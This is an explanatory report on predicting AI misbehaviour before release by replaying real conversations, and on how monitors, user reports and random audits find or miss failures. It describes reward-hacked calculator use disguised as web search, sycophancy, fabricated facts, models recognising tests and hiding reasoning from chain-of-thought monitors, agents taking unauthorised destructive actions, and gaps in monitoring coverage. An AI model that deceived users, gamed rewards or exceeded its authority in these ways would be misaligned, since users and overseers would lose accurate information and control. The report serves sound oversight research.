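1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving each the same chance. Keep the conversation up to and including the drawn message, and delete the rest.
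2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

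Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, and the draw picks the second. The replay keeps the first question, GPT-5.2's answer to it and the second question, which GPT-5.4 then answers. The replay drops the third question because the user wrote it after reading GPT-5.2's second answer, which GPT-5.4's answer has replaced. The method therefore tests one reply at a time. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

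Williams and colleagues applied this to four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are about harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly about dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, though one covers replies in which the model reasons that it is being tested.

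Drawing conversations at random removes much of the selection in a flagged log, because a conversation doesn't have to be flagged earlier to enter the sample, but the draw covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. The study used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after automatically removing identifying information. It left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding product Codex, and traffic from other companies' software. It also left out conversations with attached files, because the pipeline couldn't process them. The sample would therefore miss most cases of a failure that occurs mainly when people upload spreadsheets, however many conversations OpenAI drew.

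Williams and colleagues don't report whether OpenAI kept these conversations out of training. The users had allowed their conversations to be used for model improvement, and OpenAI lists information from users among its training sources. If a candidate model had already trained on some of the replayed conversations, it might answer them better than new ones, which would make the forecast too low.

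Replayed conversations have a clear advantage over invented tests because models are less likely to recognise them as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for a range of traditional tests. Challenging Prompts also come from real traffic, so this isn't an argument against them.

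### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

Before releasing a model, a developer first wants to know whether a given failure will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories, and three releases had a predecessor to compare with, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the failure's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Cases | Deployment simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
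|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times (13) | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism (10) | 9 (90%) | 7 (70%) |
| All changes, large or small (27) | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The second row matters because extremism accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. No model gave an unsafe reply to any extremism prompt in the set, so the test predicted no change each time, even though the real rate changed. This is a weakness of a test that models have learned to pass, but only in one category. Extremism was also so rare that GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 replies probably represents about four conversations.

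The last row better shows what a developer can expect from the next forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Deployment simulation still does better there, but by a smaller margin. It also covers the 11 categories that have no Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

### Against last time's rate

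Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a forecast that takes much less compute, which assumes that each kind of failure will be as common in GPT-5.4 as it was in GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average. The statistical test gave *p* = 0.66, so the study provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall.

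They say this is because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favors a forecast of no change, and because the simulation has a bias that matters most when the real change is small. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in only three of the nine categories where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in eight of the 11 where they changed by more. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a no-change forecast is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11 of those categories.

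The result was also sensitive to small corrections. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The new forecasts gave *p* = 0.20. The team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and fixing this raised *p* to 0.66. A correction made after the results were known also affected the comparison between the simulation and Challenging Prompts on exact rates. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmed.

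Most individual forecasts were still reasonably close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting either 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real number is 10. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably reflects lasting differences between categories, since fabricated facts were about 70 times as common as extremism in GPT-5.4. Using the previous rates as forecasts would reproduce many of those differences too.

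### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. If a user asks for 18% of 2,450, for example, the model might do the calculation in the browser tool and present the result as something it had looked up, which misleads the user about the source even if the answer is right.

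The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, which suggests that the model learned it because some part of training rewarded appearing to search. Williams and colleagues do not identify which part. OpenAI lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so the reward may have involved sources, but that is only a guess from the name.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for replaying random traffic. Williams and colleagues took past conversations with GPT-5, had GPT-5.1 write the next replies and ran their automated audit. They report that this would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. No earlier model had failed in this way, so old failures could not have supplied a test for it. But the team ran the audit after the fact, and calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. As they acknowledge,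 finding one fairly common failure is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

The method did much worse at predicting how common the same behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been far more accurate, because the simulation predicted a steep fall from that rate and the behaviour instead became about three times as common.

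To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in production, any remaining gap had to come mainly from the replay environment. Differences in the environment explained most of the largest errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from production, which it has since fixed.

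OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulation of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but an earlier version of the method missed about 95% of such hacking, so the real rate after release is better evidence. OpenAI also could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, so the fifth step, which is meant to provide that check, did not work for that release.

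### The same grader before and after release

Random sampling changes which conversations a grader labels, but it doesn't help the grader detect more kinds of failure. Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones, so any failure they can't detect is missing from both the forecast and the results used to check it.

To see what this does to the comparison, let *e* be the grader's recall for some kind of failure. Let θ_sim be the true rate of that failure in the simulation and θ_real the true rate after release. Ignoring false alarms, the comparison in step five is

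forecast / observed = (*e* × θ_sim) / (*e* × θ_real) = θ_sim / θ_real

The grader's recall cancels out when the forecast is compared with the observed rate. Suppose a failure occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies in both settings and the grader recognises one in ten. The forecast and the observed rate are both 30, so the forecast looks perfect although the true rate is ten times higher. If the grader recognises none, both numbers are zero. Close agreement therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not how much the grader misses.

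The same problem affects predictions about the direction of change. In the worked example of the coding agent, flagged failures fell much faster than real ones. An accurate simulation that used the same monitor would predict the steep fall in flags, and the log after release would match that prediction.

Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, though they accept that the graders may be imperfect. OpenAI describes its judge for fabricated facts as having lower precision. A reviewer can measure precision by checking only the replies the judge flagged, but measuring recall would take a very large sample of the replies it passed.

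The search for new kinds of failure relies on a similar assumption. Williams and colleagues found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and concluded that any new kind occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The calculation assumes that the audit recognises every new kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample, which is doubtful for a shared miss.

For dishonest behaviour, the graders also depend on the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before replying. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true after writing in its reasoning that it is false. If a model stops writing this down, the measured rate of fabricated facts falls even if its answers are no more honest.

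OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where OpenAI judged misconduct from the chain of thought, Astra also received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. Part of that drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

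It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also did better where misconduct should show in its actions. In one test, OpenAI hid an illegitimate shortcut in very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI still reports Challenging Prompts for Astra, so it has added the random method without replacing the older one.

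### Replaying a coding agent

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chat, because its commands change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased agent repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the results of the agent's commands. They gave this model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services.

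They tried this on about 120,000 transcripts of OpenAI employees using Codex. A judge saw one real and one simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. But both the judge and the model imitating the tools were based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked flaws that a different model would notice.

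OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. The simulation suggested that the newer agent would more often take serious actions that its user had not authorised, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. In one incident, a user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The match is good evidence for the simulation but, like the chat results, it would not reveal a kind of failure that the monitor misses in both settings. For example, a monitor that gives a rigged function a score of 0.35 in a real transcript will probably give it a similar score in a replay.

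### A public version for outside evaluators

Outside researchers can't draw from OpenAI's private log, so the company repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in half.

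Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that the test reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use. Overall, its errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories they consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so they contain little that resembles a long coding session.

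Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This is presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to identify any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models with published results from the auditing tool Petri, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about a model's behaviour in serious situations or because Petri's overall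 scores mostly reflect everyday faults.

They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with another judge, o3, and the order hardly changed. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so the repeat can't rule out a preference or blind spot that the company's models share. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, which gives some reason to worry about this.

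Anyone can read the WildChat prompts and the new replies, so an outside evaluator could use a grader from another company, or have people read a random sample of replies that the first grader passed. This could reveal a failure that OpenAI's graders miss in both simulated and real traffic. To learn how common the failure is in real use, the evaluator would still need OpenAI to look for it in the private log.

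## Reports from users and employees as a second source of labels

Users and employees may notice failures that OpenAI's graders can't recognise, because they often see what happens after the model has finished. But they overlook things too, and how much their reports add depends on whether they notice failures the monitor doesn't flag.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts failures by the user's reaction. A failure is *visible* if the user responds to it, for instance by correcting the model or repeating the request. It is *invisible* if the user doesn't react to it, or even thanks the model for a wrong answer. A conversation can contain both, as when a user corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the model ignored an instruction. When the engineer accepts a rigged function, the failure is invisible until something breaks.

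### Worsening mood as a clue

Users can give evidence of a failure without filing a complaint. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find failures from users' reactions to ChatGPT. The judges first searched past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. They then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted their evidence, and grouped the faults into themes. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

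Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful sign of where to look, but most violations could still be in other conversations. Sheahan published only the ratio, so the rates in the following example are invented. If the mood worsened in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the others, there would be 200 violations in the first group and 900 in the second. A search limited to the first group could find at most about 18% of all violations. Conversation length could also explain part of the doubling, because a long conversation has more room for both a bad reply and a change of mood.

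In five of Sheahan's seven published examples, the user objected to something ChatGPT had done. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources, and repeated its answer when the user questioned it. Another user waited hours for background work that ChatGPT had promised but could not do.

In the example most relevant to a monitor, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the wording left it unclear whether to delete some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking or making a backup. The user ran the code and reported that it had deleted all their data. Sheahan notes that this fault would be hard to detect without the user's feedback, because only the result showed that the assumption was wrong. OpenAI's replay method would probably miss it, since a replay stops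 at the model's reply, before the user reacts.

In the other two examples, the judge found a problem the user had not complained about. One user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly manipulative tactics. The user became anxious about whether she would reply, but the judge identified that the advice could also harm her. The other user asked ChatGPT to rewrite pleas for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges picked this conversation because the pleas mentioned the user's own distress, and Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". In both cases, the person most at risk was outside the conversation and couldn't react to ChatGPT.

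Sheahan also reports finding faults that users seemed unable to notice. But the search still relied on a change in the user's mood to lead the judges to the conversation, so they would have nothing to start from if a user left pleased with a rigged function.

### Judges compared with human experts

To test the judges, Sheahan built a set of conversations from real traffic and from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Problems were more common in this set than in ordinary use. Each judge rated the severity of any fault from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared the ratings with labels from human experts.

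The more capable judges agreed more closely with the experts. GPT-5 did best, followed by the older models o3 and o1. F1 scores followed the same order, and better recall accounted for the higher scores. Giving a judge more time to reason also helped, though less. Sheahan suggests that even o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

This is good evidence that newer models find more of what human experts recognise as faults. It gives less information about shared misses, because a fault that the experts also overlooked would count as good behaviour. GPT-5 also wrote some of the replies in the test, so it was partly judging its own work.

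Sheahan's other check compared the judges' findings with known differences between models. The judges found that GPT-5's faults were more often about tone than GPT-4o's, and that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. They found GPT-5.1 more honest and better at following instructions than GPT-5. These results matched comments on social media and OpenAI's release notes, although nobody had told the judges which faults to expect. But people who post on social media are also users, so this check can't reveal faults that users generally don't mind.

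Some users complained that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. A model trained to reduce those complaints might become too eager to please, so developers should be careful about training on user reactions. Sheahan says that OpenAI used sentiment only to direct the search, not as a training target.

### A failure that users liked

OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o on user approval, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, as well as flattering them.

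OpenAI fine-tunes its models on examples of good replies, then applies reinforcement learning. Several reward signals are used to score the model's replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

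A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

- for the honest reply: 1.0 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w*
- for the flattering reply: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*

When user ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest reply still scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.82. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.80. The ranking changes at a weight of one third, even though the main signal's scores for both replies stay the same.

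OpenAI's offline tests, which run before any user sees a model, generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although it was researching related problems. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update.

The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. If users rate flattering replies at 0.9 and honest ones at 0.5, as in the calculation, a model that flatters more will look like an improvement in both training and the test. A larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

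The main warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

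OpenAI watched user feedback, among other signals, that weekend and thanked the people who had spoken up, so users as a group could notice sycophancy. What they could report depended on how OpenAI asked and how long they had used the model. For example, a thumbs-up on one flattering answer doesn't record how the user feels after a week of them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

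Rare objections are also more likely to appear when a model has more users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 wrote to object, OpenAI would receive 5,000 objections, but a trial with 10,000 users would probably produce none. The average rating could stay high in both cases, so written objections can reveal a problem that the average doesn't show. The rate used here is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the number of complaints.

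In a shared-log loop, the developer should use thumbs-down and thumbs-up ratings differently. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so the developer can use it to send a transcript to a reviewer even if the monitor has passed it. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. If the developer treats it as a clean label, a sycophantic reply that the monitor missed will enter the training data labeled as good. The episode is evidence for the policy's half of the loop, since feedback from deployment helped train a failure into the model, but OpenAI did not describe retraining a monitor on the same feedback.

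After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. This gives more weight to testers' judgement, which does not depend on user approval. However, one correct warning does not establish how reliable testers are, and OpenAI did not report how often they raise false alarms.

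### Capture-recapture, and 20 reports out of 20

Employees who use AI agents for their own work may notice failures that ordinary users would miss, because they know the code and have to live with the results. OpenAI's monitor reportedly flagged every case that its employees flagged, but GovAI objected that employees may catch only obvious cases. The statistical method *capture-recapture* makes this objection precise.

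Biologists use the method to count animals they can't see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If a quarter of a later catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. When *n*₁ is the size of the first catch, *n*₂ the size of the second and *m* the number of fish in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Epidemiologists apply the same idea to lists of patients. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* describes how they match two lists, estimate the total number of cases, and subtract every case on either list to find how many both missed:

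missed by both = *N* − (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m*)

Suppose a monitor flags 100 real failures and employees report 20, all of them among the 100. The estimated total is 100 × 20 / 20 = 100, and the estimated number missed by both is 100 − (100 + 20 − 20) = 0. This method uses the employees' reports to test the monitor, which caught all 20. If the monitor's 100 had included only 10 of the 20, the estimate would be 200 failures, with 90 missed by both sources.

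Even under ideal conditions, 20 reports leave some doubt. A monitor that catches 86% of failures would catch all 20 reported failures about 5% of the time, and the true number of failures would then be around 116. More reports would reduce this uncertainty.

Suppose there are another 100 failures, all rigged functions, that neither the monitor nor the employees can recognise. The true total is 200, so the monitor's recall is 50%. But the monitor still flags 100 failures and employees still report 20 of the same ones, so the estimate is still 100 failures with none missed. Even 1,000 hidden failures wouldn't change the estimate, because the formula uses only failures that at least one source has recorded. Collecting more employee reports would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

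### Independent reports with related misses

The method assumes that the sources are independent and that every case has the same chance of being recorded. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which discusses workplace deaths in Norway, cites earlier work showing that neither assumption can be tested directly. The estimate is too low if a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, and too high if it is less likely.

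The worked example of the coding agent shows how large these errors can be. It began with 1,000 deleted tests, of which the monitor flags 900, and 1,000 rigged functions, of which it flags 20. Suppose employees report 210 failures in total. The estimate then depends on which ones they notice:

| Share of deleted tests employees report | Share of rigged functions employees report | Reports the monitor also flagged | Estimated failures (true total 2,000) |
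|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 180 | about 1,070 |
| 10.5% | 10.5% | 97 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 19% | 22 | about 8,860 |

In the first row, employees mostly notice the same obvious failures as the monitor, and the estimate leaves out almost half of the total. In the second, they notice both kinds equally often, and the estimate is correct even though the monitor's own flags are badly skewed. In the third, employees are good at finding what the monitor misses, so the small overlap makes the estimate far too high. The developer would see only the number of reports and the overlap, so they couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

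OpenAI's result is an extreme version of the first row, with complete overlap. This could mean the monitor is very good, or that employees and the monitor respond to the same obvious signs. The second explanation could hold even if the employees never saw the monitor's flags, because they could work separately from it and still miss the same failures.

Disease records have similar problems. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports a strong suspicion that capture-recapture studies using French hospital records underestimate the number of cases. The hospital practitioners who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere, so a patient in one source is likely to be in the others. Severity can have the same effect. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* states the expectation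 that older patients with milder whooping cough would be less likely to be tested and to appear in the surveillance system. Subtle failures by a coding agent resemble mild cases, because people may not look closely enough to record them.

Epidemiologists often recommend using at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether the other two depend on each other. The French review found only one study that had done this. An AI developer might add complaints from outside users, or flags from a monitor that works differently. But another source corrects the estimate only if it can record at least some of the hidden failures. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* notes that some patients who seek care don't appear in any source. Likewise, residents' calls could correct the policing forecasts only for crimes that residents noticed and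 reported.

An outside report is useful for training even when it can't support an estimate of the total number of failures. A single report of a rigged function that the monitor passed proves that the monitor missed something, and provides a labelled example for training both the monitor and the model. OpenAI reports that the monitor had already flagged every transcript that employees flagged. For training, this result is less encouraging than it first appears, because the employees' reports added no failures that the monitor had missed.

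### Planted failures

Developers can plant failures themselves instead of relying on people to notice real ones, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they test their monitors on synthetic attacks.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one method, developed by Storf and colleagues, produces the transcripts for such attacks:

1. Define a scenario, including the agent's environment, the user's task and the harmful aim.
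2. Have a language model write a transcript in which the agent pursues that aim.
3. Have another model check whether the transcript looks realistic.
4. Revise it until it passes.
5. Record where in the transcript the misbehaviour occurs.

The 500 transcripts in that study show agents taking extreme actions, such as copying a model's weights out of the company, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Revision adds realistic details, including failed commands and recoveries from errors.

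The main weakness is in the first step, where somebody has to imagine a kind of failure before the method can produce it, so the test is likely to omit failures no one has thought of. A rigged function is also much less conspicuous than stolen weights, and a monitor that catches one may miss the other. Finally, a language model does the realism check. If real agents' transcripts differ in ways that this model doesn't detect, the monitor may recognise planted failures more easily than real ones.

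The mix of planted failures also affects the measured recall. The monitor in the worked example should catch about 81 of 100 planted failures if 90 are deleted tests and ten are rigged functions. If the developer plants 50 of each, it should catch 46. Either figure gives the monitor's recall in real use only if the planted mix matches the real one, which the developer doesn't know.

A developer who thinks of rigged functions and plants 100 of them will find that the monitor catches about two. The developer could never learn this from 20 employee reports of deleted tests. Synthetic attacks are therefore good for measuring recall on a particular kind of failure, and a developer should publish the result for each kind separately because a single average is much harder to interpret.

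### What GovAI asks developers to publish

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures about their internal monitoring:

- the share of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a company might face.

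These figures matter because losses at each stage compound. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' output and the monitor flags 80% of the attacks it reads. Later filters keep 75% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. If attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored output, the company acts on 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 49%, of all attacks. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (the equivalent of the 80% in this example), but not how many of those attacks reach a reviewer.

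Recent incidents support the request for separate coverage figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. But its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to cover such tests. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring left out agents running outside Claude Code, the company's coding product, and missed calls to subagents, which are helpers that an agent gives part of its task.

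A stored transcript can also be incomplete. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts, partly because some runs had ended early. Even a perfect monitor would not catch a failure in the missing part. An outside report could still reveal it, because the person affected doesn't need the transcript to know that something went wrong.

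Detecting an incident can take months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search in which Anthropic selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review. Anthropic did not find one incident from January 2026 until August. If a developer trained on its log every month, that delay would allow about seven rounds of training before anyone corrected the incident's label.

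## Tax audits: paying to check cases that nothing flagged

User reports and planted failures leave out problems that nobody has noticed or imagined, but a random sample of the log can include them. To make an *audit sample*, the developer draws transcripts at random, flagged or not, and has a person or system other than the monitor review them. Every transcript then has some chance of being labeled, but most reviews will find nothing wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has dealt with this trade-off for decades by choosing most audits for the tax they are likely to recover and a small number at random.

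### Why the IRS audits people at random

The IRS scores tax returns for risk, and a high score makes an *operational audit* more likely. These audits are meant to collect unpaid tax. Like a monitor's flags, they can't show how much goes undetected elsewhere, and a form of evasion that doesn't raise the score would rarely appear in their results.

The IRS therefore runs a separate set of random audits, the National Research Program (NRP). The programme measures compliance for different taxes and groups of taxpayers to help the agency find where the problems are, according to *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for the IRS. The sample is *stratified*, so the IRS sorts returns into groups, for example by income or self-employment, and draws at random within each group. The results are used in estimating the *tax gap*, the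 difference between tax owed and tax paid on time. The gap averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

The random audits also supply the training data for the model that scores returns. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS doesn't use operational audits to fit that model. This avoids the problem with the shared-log loop, in which a model's choices determine what its successor learns.

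A developer could copy this by training the monitor only on an audit sample, but the sample would contain very few failures. In the data that Henderson and colleagues used, about 47% of randomly chosen audits recovered at least $200. Ten thousand of those audits would find thousands of errors, while 10,000 random transcripts might contain ten failures. The monitor therefore still needs flagged transcripts, and the audit sample has to supplement them.

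### What random audits cost

Henderson and colleagues measured the trade-off using NRP audits from 2006 to 2014. Examiners had already audited every return in the data, so the researchers could hide the results and reveal only those for the returns that a method selected. Each year, a method could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and its audit results became available a year later. Each method also had to produce an estimate of the average error across all the returns. A machine-learning model used 500 pieces of information from each return to predict how much tax an audit would recover. Every method selected returns at random for the first two years, and the researchers repeated the test on 20 subsamples.

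They proposed a method called *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, which works as follows:

1. Predict the yield of each return and group returns with similar predictions into bins.
2. Draw a bin at random, favouring those with higher predictions.
3. Draw a return at random from that bin and audit it.
4. Weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the policing correction.

One setting controls how strongly the draw favours high predictions, and another can guarantee each bin a minimum chance of being drawn. In the table, bias is the distance between the true figure and the average estimate over the 20 runs, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

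| How the method chose audits | Tax recovered | Audits recovering under $200 | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted yield | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest yield plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for less spread | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
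| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing audits entirely at random recovered $30.9 million less than choosing them by yield. The difference arose over the last seven years, or 4,200 audits, so each random audit recovered about $7,400 less on average. Random selection also put more people through audits that found little or nothing, which critics of random audits consider unfair to honest taxpayers.

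Mixing the two aims gave up far less revenue. Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered within about 5% to 7% of the highest total, and the uncertainty ranges for revenue overlapped. But its estimates were noisy. Combining bias and spread, the typical error was about 31% for the revenue setting, compared with 19% for choosing by yield alone. Choosing by yield alone, though biased, would therefore have been better for anyone who needed a single estimate and cared only about its likely error.

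An agency has reason to prefer the unbiased method because its errors are random. The agency can calculate their spread from the selection probabilities, and they tend to cancel out over several years. Bias is harder to deal with because the agency can't calculate it without knowing the true figure, and repeating the same method doesn't reduce it.

Adding some random audits to the yield-based ones gave the smallest combined error, about 10%, but the estimate relied on the model's predictions for unaudited returns. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates like this unacceptable for many public purposes because they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. Such estimates would also work poorly for finding shared misses, since a monitor's predictions are wrong for those transcripts.

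### Fewer random audits

The IRS loses little revenue when it cuts random audits, so they are easy to cut. They began in 1964 under an earlier programme, and the first round of the National Research Program (NRP) selected about 46,000 taxpayers, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007). GAO puts the yearly sample at 12,500 to 14,200 returns for most of the following decade, and at about 4,000 for 2017. The IRS attributed the drop to declining resources.

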